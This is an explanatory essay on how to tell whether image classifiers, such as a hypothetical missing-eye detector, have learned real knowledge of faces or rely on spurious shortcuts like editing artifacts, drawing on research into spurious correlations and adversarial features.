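# Do vision models know what faces are like, or do they rely on shortcuts?

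## The question and what each answer predicts

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Most are neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of example pictures. This produces a rule that works on the examples, but no programmer wrote it, so researchers have to find out afterwards what it is.

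Faces are a convenient case for studying what rule a vision model has learned. People know that a face has two eyes, a nose and a mouth, and roughly where they sit, and they apply this to photographs, cartoons and masks without further instruction. A network that sorts pictures of faces correctly may hold similar information, or it may react to something else that happened to accompany the labels in its training pictures. Researchers call the second kind of rule a shortcut, meaning that it works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere.

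### A classifier for missing eyes

Suppose an engineer collects 1,000 photographs of faces. She uses editing software to remove the left eye from 500 of them and fill the gap with skin. She labels the edited pictures "missing" and the others "complete", then trains a network on all 1,000. This network is a missing-part classifier, a model trained to detect whether a face image lacks a part such as an eye. She tests it on 200 more photographs prepared in the same way, and it classifies 196 of them (98%) correctly. Has the network learned what faces are like?

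A feature is any property of the image that the network could use, such as a dark disc under an eyebrow or an unusually smooth patch of skin. The training distribution is the whole range of pictures that the engineer's way of collecting and editing would produce, and her 1,000 pictures are a sample of it. Her 200 further pictures are a held-out test, because they come from the same distribution but the network never trained on them. This test identifies a network that has only memorised its examples. An out-of-distribution test uses pictures that differ systematically from the training pictures, such as pencil drawings or photographs of people who have lost an eye.

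A small experiment shows why the held-out score is less informative than it looks. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort these pictures correctly by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but it dropped to random guessing when the experimenters broke the link between shape and location, so it had been using location. The engineer's 200 pictures have the same weakness as the new pictures that kept the old layout, because every face in them that lacks an eye has also been through the editing software.

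Training may not settle on a sensible rule even when one is available. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different predictors with equally good held-out scores. They tested realistic pipelines for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights. The held-out scores stayed level, but performance on specially designed stress tests varied from one trained network to another. So the engineer could in principle train twice on the same photographs, get 98% both times, and end up with two networks that work by different rules.

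### What would count as knowledge of faces

"Knowing what faces are like" must be defined so that a test could show that a model lacks this knowledge. Here, a model has world knowledge of faces if it has information about which parts faces have, how many and where, and can apply it to parts, media and questions not covered in training. A model can have this knowledge to different degrees. For example, it may extend what it learned about left eyes to right eyes but not to noses, or to noses in photographs but not in drawings.

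*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies models that predict sequences and makes precise the demand that knowledge should carry over to new questions. It describes a world model as a set of states and a mapping $\phi$ that assigns a state to each input $x$. A task fits the world model if its correct answers depend only on the state, so that $y = g(\phi(x))$ for some function $g$. For faces, the state $\phi(x)$ would be a list of the parts in the picture and their positions. "Is the left eye missing?" and "How many eyes are there?" would be two choices of $g$. A model that has learned the states should pick up a new $g$ from a handful of examples. Across many small made-up tasks, Vafa and colleagues check whether inputs in the same state get the same answer and whether inputs in different states typically get different ones. The second check is needed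 because a model that always gives the same answer passes the first.

Their main example is planetary motion. A network trained on simulated orbits predicted trajectories accurately, even for solar systems it had not been trained on. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict gravitational force. The resulting force law bore no resemblance to Newton's, and it changed with the slice of data. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaved as if it had developed separate heuristics for separate tasks. The result concerns sequences, not images, and it doesn't prove that the network lacked the relevant information, which might be present in a form that the brief further training did not use. Still, it shows that a network can perform excellently on one task while very little of what it learned transfers to a closely related one.

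### Two distinctions and four possibilities

The engineer's network could have gone wrong by using a property of the picture that has nothing to do with eyes, or by using the right property but learning nothing beyond it.

A task-relevant feature, such as the presence of a left eye here, bears on the true label because of what the label means. A spurious cue predicts the label in the training data but can change without changing the true label. Smoothed skin is a spurious cue because an editor can smooth the skin of a face that has both eyes. Whether or not a feature is task-relevant, it may be general or narrow. A narrow feature is useful for only one task or one part of the face.

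Machine-learning researchers do not always keep these matters apart. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and sorted them by the grounds on which each treats a correlation as spurious. In 104 papers the ground was relevance to the task, and in 126 it was whether the correlation holds on unseen data, with some papers in both groups. A correlation can be spurious on one ground but not the other. In Bell and Wang's example, the range of the tides predicts how bright the night will be because both depend on the phase of the moon. The tide has no effect on the brightness, yet the prediction would hold up well on new nights. Their second ground is about new data, whereas "general" as used here also covers new questions, which Vafa and colleagues add.

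Crossing the two distinctions gives four possibilities for the missing-part classifier.

The network may have general knowledge of faces, including which parts they usually have and where those parts go. If so, it would detect a missing left eye as one of many possible departures from a normal face. With suitable examples, it should also learn quickly to answer new questions, such as ones about noses or the number of eyes.

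The network may detect eyes, which is relevant to the task but narrow. One part of the network responds to a left eye, a later part reverses that response, and the output is "missing" whenever the network detects no left eye. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that networks can implement such a reversal. This rule is a valid way to do the task, but it contains no information about noses or how many eyes a face should have.

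The model may be detecting edit traces, which is spurious and narrow. An edit trace is blur, noise or another mark left by the software that removed or changed a part. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, studied detectors meant to flag pictures with AI-generated regions. A common kind of editing tool passes the entire picture through an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image and rebuilds it. This slightly changes fine detail everywhere, even outside the edited region. When they ran real photographs through the autoencoder without generating any new content, one detector flagged 91% of them as fake, compared with 1% of the untouched photographs. They also trained a classifier on edited pictures, starting from CLIP, a widely used network that had learned from images paired with captions. It scored 98.4% on held-out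 pictures with the trace. On pictures with the same generated content but no trace in the background, it scored 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. The engineer's 98% could easily come from detecting edit traces too.

Finally, the model may know what faces contain but misuse that knowledge, giving the answer that fits most faces without checking the picture. The clearest examples come from vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed an essential part from the objects in 118 pictures, such as the engines of an airplane, and asked ten such models whether the part was visible. The models reported the part as visible in 93% to 98% of the original pictures, but correctly answered "not visible" for only 44% to 75% of the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on the originals and lowest on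 the edited pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) had found a similar gap in five earlier-generation models. All five answered perfectly on familiar subjects in their normal form, but they averaged 17% accuracy when counting elements in altered versions. About three quarters of their answers on the altered pictures matched what common knowledge would suggest.

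This last possibility cannot fully explain the behaviour of the engineer's own network, because half of her test pictures lack an eye and a rule that always returned "complete" would score 50%. It could still contribute, for example by making the network answer "complete" in doubtful cases, and it becomes a serious candidate once she replaces her small classifier with a large pretrained model and asks it the question in words.

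A model can therefore use both knowledge and a shortcut, or neither. Eye detection uses neither, because it doesn't rely on a spurious cue and involves almost no information about faces. Answering from what faces usually look like is in a sense both, because the knowledge is real but this way of using it fails exactly when a face is unusual. Showing that the classifier does not depend on edit traces therefore rules out one shortcut, but does not show that the classifier has any knowledge of faces. It would also be a mistake to conclude that a vision-language model lacks knowledge of eyes because it overlooks a missing one, since it may still have a good deal of correct information about them.

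The four possibilities are best treated as pure cases, and an actual network may combine them. The CLIP-based classifier of Nebioglu and colleagues is an example. Without the trace, its accuracy was close to chance, but it still tended to give edited pictures higher scores than real ones. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen edited picture outranks a randomly chosen real one, was 0.825, where chance is 0.5. The classifier had evidently learned something about the generated content too, but its cut-off between "real" and "fake" depended on the trace.

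### Tests on which the possibilities disagree

To choose between the four answers, the engineer needs pictures for which they predict different outputs. The table gives their predictions for six tests. These predictions assume that, for a network with general face knowledge, "missing" has come to mean that any usual part is absent, and that a part hidden from view does not count as absent.

| Test | General face knowledge | Eye detection | Edit-trace detection | Answering from the usual |
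|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit control: a complete face, edited in the same way | "Complete" | "Complete" | "Missing" | "Complete" |
| Unedited photograph of a person without a left eye | "Missing" | "Missing" | "Complete" | "Complete" |
| Nose removed with the same software | "Missing" | "Complete" | "Missing" | "Complete" |
| Third eye added with the same software | "Complete"; three eyes if the task is counting | "Complete"; no basis for a count | "Missing" | "Complete"; two eyes if the task is counting |
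| Pair of drawn faces, one without a left eye | Correct on both | Correct on both only if the detector covers drawn eyes | Same output for both | "Complete" for both |
| Left eye hidden by hair | "Complete" | "Missing" | "Complete" | "Complete" |

The edit control is a face edited in the same way as the test images but with every part left in place. It takes the least work of these tests, but it is also the easiest to get slightly wrong. If the engineer has the software remove and repaint a patch of cheek, the trace may differ from the one around a removed eye, and the network may pass only because of that difference. Current studies of vision-language models include such controls. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes running unaltered example pictures through the same image model that produced the altered ones, while keeping their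 labels unchanged. The comparison is strongest when the original, the edit control and the version without an eye all come from one photograph. D'Amour and colleagues call a test on such matched sets a contrastive evaluation, and recommend it because an average over many different pictures can obscure the effect of a particular change.

In the nose test, general face knowledge and edit-trace detection both predict that the network will output "missing" when the nose is digitally removed. That output alone therefore doesn't show that the network has a general idea of faces. An engineer would also need to run the edit control, or test faces whose nose is absent without any editing. Unedited photographs may differ from the training pictures in other ways, though. For example, pictures of people who have lost an eye may come largely from clinics, with clinical lighting and a plain background.

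Adding a third eye reveals little while the engineer's network has only two labels, because "complete" is a defensible output for a face with three eyes. She would need to change the task to counting, for instance by training the network further on a few ordinary faces with one or two visible eyes, which is again the method of Vafa and colleagues. Clean pictures with the wrong number of body parts are also hard to make. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* used animals with an altered number of legs for its counting task, and reports that only 110 of 302 candidate images were good enough to keep.

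The drawings have to come in pairs, one with an eye and one without. An eye detector that responds only to photographic eyes would return "missing" for every drawing, so it would appear to succeed on the drawings without an eye.

Hair over an eye is the only case where it is sensible to rely on what is usual, because no one can see whether the eye is there and a person would assume that it is. This test therefore separates eye detection from the other three possibilities, but not general face knowledge from answering from what is usual. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a good out-of-distribution test needs a well-defined intended solution, and the hair test has one only after the engineer decides whether a hidden eye counts as missing. Guo and colleagues found that model outputs sometimes described a removed part as covered or outside the frame. Describing an eye as covered is reasonable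 when hair is over it, but wrong if the image shows bare skin there.

Researchers do not yet routinely write down predictions before running tests, but Nie, Xu and colleagues (2026) come close in *Hypergraph Normal World Models for Logical Visual Anomaly Detection*. Their system learns from pictures of correctly packed breakfast boxes and scores how abnormal each new picture is. They reasoned that if the score reflects how a box should be arranged, shuffling blocks of the image representation should raise it sharply, while slight noise in the same representation should hardly change it. A score based only on local appearance should respond to the noise as well. Shuffling raised the average score from 0.67 to 83.80, and noise changed it by 0.16. The prediction held, but it was fairly safe because the score includes terms that measure relations between regions, so some reaction to shuffling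 is built in. A thorough shuffle is also a much bigger disturbance than slight noise. The experiment covered only one product, and its reasoning applies to faces better than its numbers do.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence than it may seem. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that when many rules fit the training data equally well, a model can do well on one out-of-distribution test by accident and still fail unexpectedly on another. An edit-trace detector, for example, passes the nose test by accident. Telling the four possibilities apart therefore requires comparing results across several rows of the table.

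### How much one result should change the odds

A calculation shows how differently the 98% score and the edit control bear on the question. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Take just two of the possibilities, edit-trace detection ($T$) and eye detection ($D$), and suppose the engineer starts out thinking them equally likely. By Bayes' rule, a result $E$ changes the odds between them as follows:

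$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(D \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid D)}$$

Let $E$ be the score of 98% on held-out pictures. We would expect this score both from a network that detects edit traces and from one that detects eyes. If the score is equally probable under both, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1. A score of 99%, or a held-out test with ten times as many pictures, would also leave the odds unchanged, as long as both rules fit the pictures equally well.

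Now she runs the edit control, and the network returns "missing" for a large share of complete faces. Suppose a false-alarm rate this high has probability 0.9 if the network detects edit traces, allowing for the possibility that the control fails to reproduce the trace. Assume it has probability 0.05 if the network detects eyes, allowing for the possibility that the editing damaged eyes it was supposed to leave intact. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, so the odds are now 18 to 1 in favour of edit traces, a probability of about 95%.

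If the false-alarm rate had been low, the ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.95, or odds of 9.5 to 1 in favour of eye detection, so the test is informative either way.

The final odds also depend on the starting odds. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its performance. Someone who follows that advice might start at 3 to 1 for edit traces and end at 54 to 1, while someone who started at 9 to 1 for eye detection would end at only 2 to 1 for edit traces. Repeating the control on another hundred faces with the same software would not multiply the odds by 18 again, because any flaw in the first batch would probably affect the second too. A control made with different software would provide more additional evidence.

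The edit control cannot distinguish general face knowledge from eye detection if a high false-alarm rate is equally unlikely under both. If these two explanations and edit-trace detection each start with a third of the probability, a high rate raises edit traces to 90% and lowers the other two to 5% each. A low rate lowers edit traces to 5% and raises the other two to 47.5% each. The engineer would then have good reason to believe that her network responds to eyes, but no more reason than before to believe that it would notice a missing nose.

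## How task-relevant features differ from spurious cues

Most people would say that the presence of an eye is relevant to the missing-part classifier's task and that edit traces are spurious. It is harder to say what makes a feature relevant or spurious. Researchers have given at least four answers, which agree about edit traces but disagree about scars, eye patches and teeth. These answers are easier to compare using a version of the engineer's dataset with exact counts.

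### A blur rule and an eye rule

Suppose an engineer removes an eye from 500 of 1,000 photos of faces, and the editing software leaves a blurred patch in 490 of the edited photos. Blur also appears in 10 of the 500 intact faces, perhaps because the camera was out of focus. A rule that outputs "missing" whenever it detects blur is right about 490 edited faces and 490 intact ones, so it scores 98%.

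An eye rule outputs "missing" whenever no left eye is visible. It labels all 500 edited faces correctly but mislabels 30 intact ones in which hair covers the eye, so its accuracy is 97%, one percentage point lower than the shortcut's.

Combining the rules works even better. Suppose none of the 30 faces with hair over the eye is blurred, and consider a rule that outputs "missing" only if there is blur and no visible eye. It is right about 490 edited faces and all 500 intact ones, or 99%. Blur compensates for exactly the faces on which the eye rule fails, so training that rewards nothing but accuracy favours a network that uses both. (Training also tends to favour whichever cue is easier to learn, which is a separate matter.)

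Now the engineer collects 200 unedited photographs, 100 of people who naturally lack a left eye and 100 of people with both eyes. None is blurred, so the blur rule and the combined rule both return "complete" every time, and their accuracy falls to 50%. If hair covers the left eye in 6 of the 100 intact faces, the same rate as before, the eye rule classifies 194 photographs correctly and its accuracy stays at 97%.

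### Links that break elsewhere

On the statistical account, a cue is spurious if its link to the label breaks in other environments. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, use the word in this way for backgrounds, textures and secondary objects, whose correlation with the label tends to change when real-world data change. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a formal version. Each picture has a class label $y$, which governs its core features, and a second label $b$, which governs its spurious ones. The two labels are linked in training and independent at test time:

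$$P_{\text{train}}(y,b) \neq P_{\text{train}}(y)\,P_{\text{train}}(b), \qquad P_{\text{test}}(y,b) = P_{\text{test}}(y)\,P_{\text{test}}(b)$$

In the engineer's data, $y$ records whether an eye is missing and $b$ records whether the photograph is blurred. They disagree in only 20 of the 1,000 photographs: 10 sharp faces missing an eye and 10 blurred faces with both eyes. These 20 are the training set's only evidence against the blur rule.

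How strongly a cue predicts the labels in training doesn't help to identify whether it is spurious. Blur predicts the engineer's labels slightly better than the visible eye does, and real data can be similar. *FiLoRA* (2026) found that in RAVDESS, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions, surface features of the picture revealed about as much about the labels as facial expressions did. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a correlation of exactly 1 can be spurious.

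The statistical account doesn't specify which other environments count. The eye rule would also fail in an environment where everyone wears sunglasses. As Bell and Wang point out, every correlation fails in some data, so requiring a correlation to hold in all possible data would make every correlation spurious. Researchers often restrict the requirement to "natural" changes, but then someone must decide whether that means pictures from another city or from another continent.

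The choice matters most for cues that exist outside the dataset. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish two origins of spurious correlations, using the task of sorting birds into waterbirds and landbirds. If only the waterbird pictures have a photographer's signature, the correlation comes from how people collected the data. If waterbirds appear mostly in front of water, the correlation exists in the world. Edit blur is of the first kind, so it shows up at once when the model is tested on a fresh sample of unedited faces. A correlation that exists in the world can persist across many fresh samples. To break it, someone has to look for waterbirds on land, which they would only do if they already suspected that the background was a spurious cue.

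### What belongs to the object

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) defines core attributes as visual features that are always part of the object's definition. Spurious attributes are likely to appear with the object but are not part of it, such as the flowers around a butterfly or the fingers next to a plaster. Neither definition mentions other environments.

They applied the definition to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For 232 of the classes, they took the five neurons in a trained network that contributed most to recognising the class. Five crowd workers looked at the pictures that activated each neuron most, with the responsible regions highlighted, and decided whether those regions showed the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 1,000 of the 1,160 neurons responded to core attributes and 160 to spurious ones.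 For the class "space bar", all five neurons responded to spurious attributes.

This procedure is practical because it needs no pictures from new environments, but any arbitrary choices in the list of labels affect what counts as relevant. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet picture of a person holding up a fish. The dataset has a class for the fish, a tench, but none for "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant, even though anyone describing the photograph would surely mention the person.

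The definition also fits missing features badly. A left eye is clearly part of what makes a face complete, but "missing" is not an object and has no parts. If a worker had to say whether the blurred patch was on the main object, a separate object or the background, they would have to choose the main object because the patch is on the face, and the blur would then count as a core feature.

### Changing one thing at a time

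The causal account replaces the definition with an imagined experiment in which we change the feature, hold everything else fixed and see whether the true label changes. If the engineer sharpens the blurred skin on a face with a missing eye, the label stays the same because the eye is still missing, but if she puts the eye back, the label changes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) gives the general criterion that a feature is spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it.

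Statisticians usually define "spurious" in causal terms, but Bell and Wang found causal definitions in only 12 of the 287 machine-learning papers they reviewed. Causal definitions are hard to test on a training set because the images are fixed, and nobody can go back and change one thing in the scene. Image editing partly solves this problem, although each edit may introduce artifacts.

The experiment makes sense only if the "true label" stands for a fact about the face. The engineer labelled her pictures from a record of which ones she had edited, so the editing produced both the label and the blur. If that record defined the true label, painting an eye back in would not change it.

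Testing whether a feature is necessary can also mark relevant features as spurious. Singla and Feizi first told their crowd workers that an attribute is spurious if removing it would not change the label. The workers reasonably marked limbs as spurious for the class "dog", because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog, so Singla and Feizi switched to a criterion based on the definition of the object. An object with many parts can usually be identified without any one of them. The causal test works better for a classifier that detects missing parts. Removing the left eye does not change the label "face", so the eye fails the test for that label, but it does change the label "complete" to "missing a part".

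Singla and Feizi also describe a formal criterion, which they take from earlier work. Let $L$ be the label, $C$ the core feature and $S$ the spurious one. Then $S$ should carry no further information about $L$ once $C$ is known:

$$P(L \mid C, S) = P(L \mid C)$$

Blur meets this condition if $C$ is "the eye is absent", since $C$ then settles the label, but not if $C$ is "no eye is visible". The engineer has 530 training faces with no visible eye. All 490 blurred ones lack the eye, but only 10 of the 40 sharp ones do, and the other 30 have hair over it. Among these faces, blur still carries information about the label, so by this criterion it would not be spurious. Singla and Feizi call the criterion incomplete because it may leave out other confounding factors. In the engineer's case, it gives the expected result only if someone has already stated the core feature exactly, which is most of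 the work of distinguishing core features from spurious ones.

### What the designer intended

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules instead of features, based on which data each rule works on. Some rules don't even fit the training data, such as one that outputs "missing" whenever a picture contains skin. Others fit the training data but fail the held-out test. Shortcuts fit the training data and pass the held-out test, but fail on systematically different pictures. The intended solution works on those pictures too. The blur rule is a shortcut in this scheme because it passes the held-out test but fails on unedited faces.

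Because this account applies to rules, it can reject a rule that uses a genuine property of the object. One of their examples is a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks of the time classified as an elephant. Elephants do have that texture, so it would be odd to call it spurious. In terms of the earlier distinction, it is relevant but narrow. The rule is faulty because it treats texture as the whole definition of an elephant and ignores shape.

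The eye rule is not quite the intended solution either, if the engineer wanted hidden eyes to count as present. It still scores 97% on unedited faces but makes the same mistakes about hair.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that for complex problems it is mostly impossible to formalise. It can't simply be defined as the way a person would do the task, because designers may want a system that outperforms people, as in medicine. Bell and Wang go further and argue that a correlation is rarely spurious because of the data itself, and more often because of what developers or users expect. This seems right about where the standard comes from, but it doesn't make every rule equally good. Once the engineer has decided what "missing" means, the blur rule scores 50% on unedited faces whatever she expects.

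### Skin, scars, patches and teeth

Edit blur is an easy case. Four other cues show how far the accounts diverge.

The smooth skin that the software uses to fill the gap is harder to judge than blur, because it is partly what a missing eye looks like. Unbroken skin in the place of an eye guarantees that no eye is visible. But people who have lost an eye often still have eyelids or a socket, so a rule that requires smooth skin would miss them, and the cue is spurious on the statistical account. The causal test gives mixed results. If the engineer roughens the skin, the eye is still missing, so smoothness is spurious. If she replaces the skin with an eye, the label changes, but she has both removed the skin and added an eye. The two can't occupy the same place, so it isn't clear what holding the rest fixed would mean.

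A surgical scar beside an empty socket has a real connection to the missing eye, because the operation that removed the eye also left the scar. The two may therefore occur together in one hospital after another, and the scar may count as relevant under the statistical account until someone tests people who were born without an eye. The other two accounts rule it out immediately: the definitional account because a scar is no part of what it means to lack an eye, and the causal account because covering the scar with make-up does not change whether the eye is missing.

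The true label for a face with an eye patch depends on what "missing" means. If it means that no eye is visible, putting on a patch changes the label, so the patch is causally relevant. If it means that the person has no eye there, putting on a patch doesn't change the label. The patch is then at best evidence of a missing eye, and how strong that evidence is depends on whether the photographs come from an eye clinic or a costume party.

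*Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* (Zhang, Fryer and colleagues, 2025) extracts features from image captions and measures how strongly each pair goes together, using the coefficient $\phi$, which runs from −1 to 1. It calls the correlation between visible teeth and smiles "expected and entirely benign", because such links usually hold up in new data. Under the causal account, the correlation is not benign, because visible teeth are neither necessary nor sufficient for a smile. People can smile with their mouths closed, and they show their teeth at the dentist without smiling. Whether this matters depends on how common closed-mouth smiles are where the classifier will be used.

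Zhang and colleagues therefore have a person review the most strongly correlated pairs and pick out the ones that could harm the task. The coefficient could not do this alone. For blur and the engineer's labels,

$$\phi = \frac{490 \times 490 - 10 \times 10}{500 \times 500} = 0.96$$

$\phi$ is about 0.94 for "no visible eye", so a list sorted by $\phi$ would put it directly below blur.

### How the task decides the verdict

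The case of the patch suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the label rather than the accounts. The engineer's photographs fit at least three questions, and the two rules' scores depend on which one she means. In the table, the photographs and rules stay the same and only the meaning of the label changes. As before, none of the faces with hair over the eye is blurred.

| What the label records | Blur rule, training photographs | Eye rule, training photographs | Blur rule, unedited photographs | Eye rule, unedited photographs |
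|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the person lacks a left eye | 98% | 97% | 50% | 97% |
| Whether the left eye is out of sight | 95% | 100% | 47% | 100% |
| Whether software removed an eye | 98% | 97% | 100% | 47% |

In the second row, faces with hair over the eye count as "missing", so the eye rule makes no mistakes. In the third row, the correct answer is "no" for all 200 unedited photographs, because none has had an eye removed by software. The blur rule returns "no" for all of them, but the eye rule returns "yes" for the 100 people who lack an eye and the 6 with hair over it. For someone who wants to detect edited pictures, blur is useful evidence and a missing eye is the shortcut.

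The first and third questions have the same answer for every training photograph, so nobody can tell from the photographs and labels alone which one the engineer had in mind. She has to say which she meant, or add pictures for which the two answers differ.

Steinmann and colleagues make the same point with birds. The background is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the background is relevant and the birds' features become spurious. Some researchers now build this judgement into their procedure. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which covers jokes, press releases, peer reviews and other texts, declares spurious features separately for each task. A language model judges whether features that pass two earlier tests measure the capture, selection or context of an item rather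 than the quality of the work. The resulting list for jokes includes posting time, and the list for a question-and-answer site includes the position of an answer. Edit blur would clearly belong on such a list for the first two questions in the table. The procedure makes the judgement explicit, but it is still a judgement about meaning.

### Patterns that generalise but mean nothing to people

All the spurious cues discussed so far fail in some situation that matters to the engineer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks also use patterns that people can't see or make sense of, but that still work on new, ordinary photographs. Their evidence comes from adversarial examples, pictures that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

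They define a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a number to each picture, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature is $\rho$-useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho$$

For the engineer's blur, this correlation is the same 0.96 as before. A feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the correlation survives the most damaging change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$, which here contains only tiny changes:

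$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some positive $\rho$ but fails the second for every $\gamma \geq 0$. It predicts the label in ordinary pictures, but an invisible change to the picture can destroy or reverse the prediction.

To test whether such features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled to a person. For example, they took a picture of a dog, chose another class at random, such as "cat", and altered the picture imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat". They then stored the picture with that label. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it scored 63.3%, where guessing gives 10% and a network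 trained on the normal data scored 95.3%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the network trained on the altered pictures scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for one trained on the normal data.

In a second version of the experiment, which is harder to explain away, each class always received the same wrong label, so every dog became a "cat". A network that relied on visible shapes would learn to call dogs cats and get almost every ordinary picture wrong. But the network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on restricted ImageNet, so it must have learned something from the invisible changes that also helps with ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. They call adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon because people decide which changes ought not to matter.

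In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published that year, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations had introduced faint traces of ordinary, visible features. He found that these traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random labels. This weakens the first experiment considerably, but it seems to be less of a problem for the second, where the visible features of the original pictures strongly indicate the wrong class.

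In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. These examples result from flaws in one classifier and reveal no pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, since they claim only that useful non-robust features exist, not that they explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial samples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not.

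*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard. If non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. The paper concludes that they are not real features. This objection matters for the question of face knowledge because a pattern may separate cats from dogs in new photographs and still be of little use for other tasks.

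The statistical and causal accounts disagree about these patterns, as they do about teeth and smiles. The patterns remain predictive on new photographs, so they are not spurious on the ordinary statistical account, but they are spurious on the causal account because changing them does not turn a dog into a cat. If the engineer's classifier used such a pattern, it could score well on the unedited photographs without responding to eyes. Her 97% on unedited faces would then be weaker evidence for eye detection than it looks, and she would have to change the eye itself to test whether the classifier responds to it.

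A spurious cue can survive tiny changes to the image, so fragility is also a poor definition of spuriousness. An eye patch is too large for an imperceptible change to remove, but it is a spurious cue if the label is whether the person has an eye.

### The call for exact definitions

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that existing studies lack precise definitions that separate core features from shortcuts. They identify three competing definitions, based on failure under changed data, non-causal correlation and fragility under adversarial changes. They instead define a core feature as one that takes the same value for two inputs exactly when those inputs have the same label. By this definition, "the eye is absent" is a core feature for the engineer's first question, but "no eye is visible" is not, because hair can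 hide an eye that is present.

A shortcut, by contrast, is always relative to another feature and to a particular model $f$. To compare blur ($\alpha$) with the absence of the eye ($\beta$), take all pairs of pictures that differ in blur but agree about the eye, and call this set $\Omega_\alpha$. Let $\Omega_\beta$ contain the pairs that agree in blur but differ about the eye. For each set $k$, compute

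$$S_k(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta_{f(X_i),f(X_j)} - \delta_{Y(X_i),Y(X_j)} \,\big|\, (X_i,X_j)\sim\Omega_k\big]$$

where $Y$ is the true label and $\delta$ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. The score is negative if the model separates pairs that belong together, and positive if it groups pairs that belong apart. Blur is a shortcut relative to the eye if $S_\alpha < S_\beta$, and the shortcut bias is $(S_\beta - S_\alpha)/2$, which lies between 0 and 1.

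The blur rule separates every pair in $\Omega_\alpha$, even though the labels agree, so $S_\alpha = -1$. It groups every pair in $\Omega_\beta$, even though the labels differ, so $S_\beta = 1$. Its bias is therefore 1, the maximum.

The eye rule ignores blur, so its bias should be 0, but it is about 0.03 because all 30 of the rule's mistakes are on sharp faces. These mistakes make it wrongly separate 300 of the 9,800 pairs in $\Omega_\alpha$ and wrongly group 300 of the 9,800 in $\Omega_\beta$. Blur therefore counts as a shortcut for a rule that does not use it. Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists, any model whose accuracy lies strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut relative to it. They take this as a sign that shortcut learning is almost inevitable. Given the eye rule, another possible reading is that the definition also picks up ordinary mistakes that happen to be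 unevenly distributed.

Whether a feature counts as core also depends on which pictures are in the sample space. If all 500 edited faces and no others were blurred, and the sample space contained only pictures made this way, blur would qualify as a core feature, just as the missing eye does. Adding one sharp photograph of a person born without a left eye would disqualify blur.

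## Training experiments with a planted cue

The engineer didn't add the blur to her photographs on purpose, so she doesn't know exactly where it is and can't remove it cleanly. Researchers avoid this problem by planting their own cue. They mark the training pictures in a way that predicts the label, train a network, and test it on pictures where the mark is absent or goes with the wrong label. If accuracy falls sharply, the network was relying on the mark.

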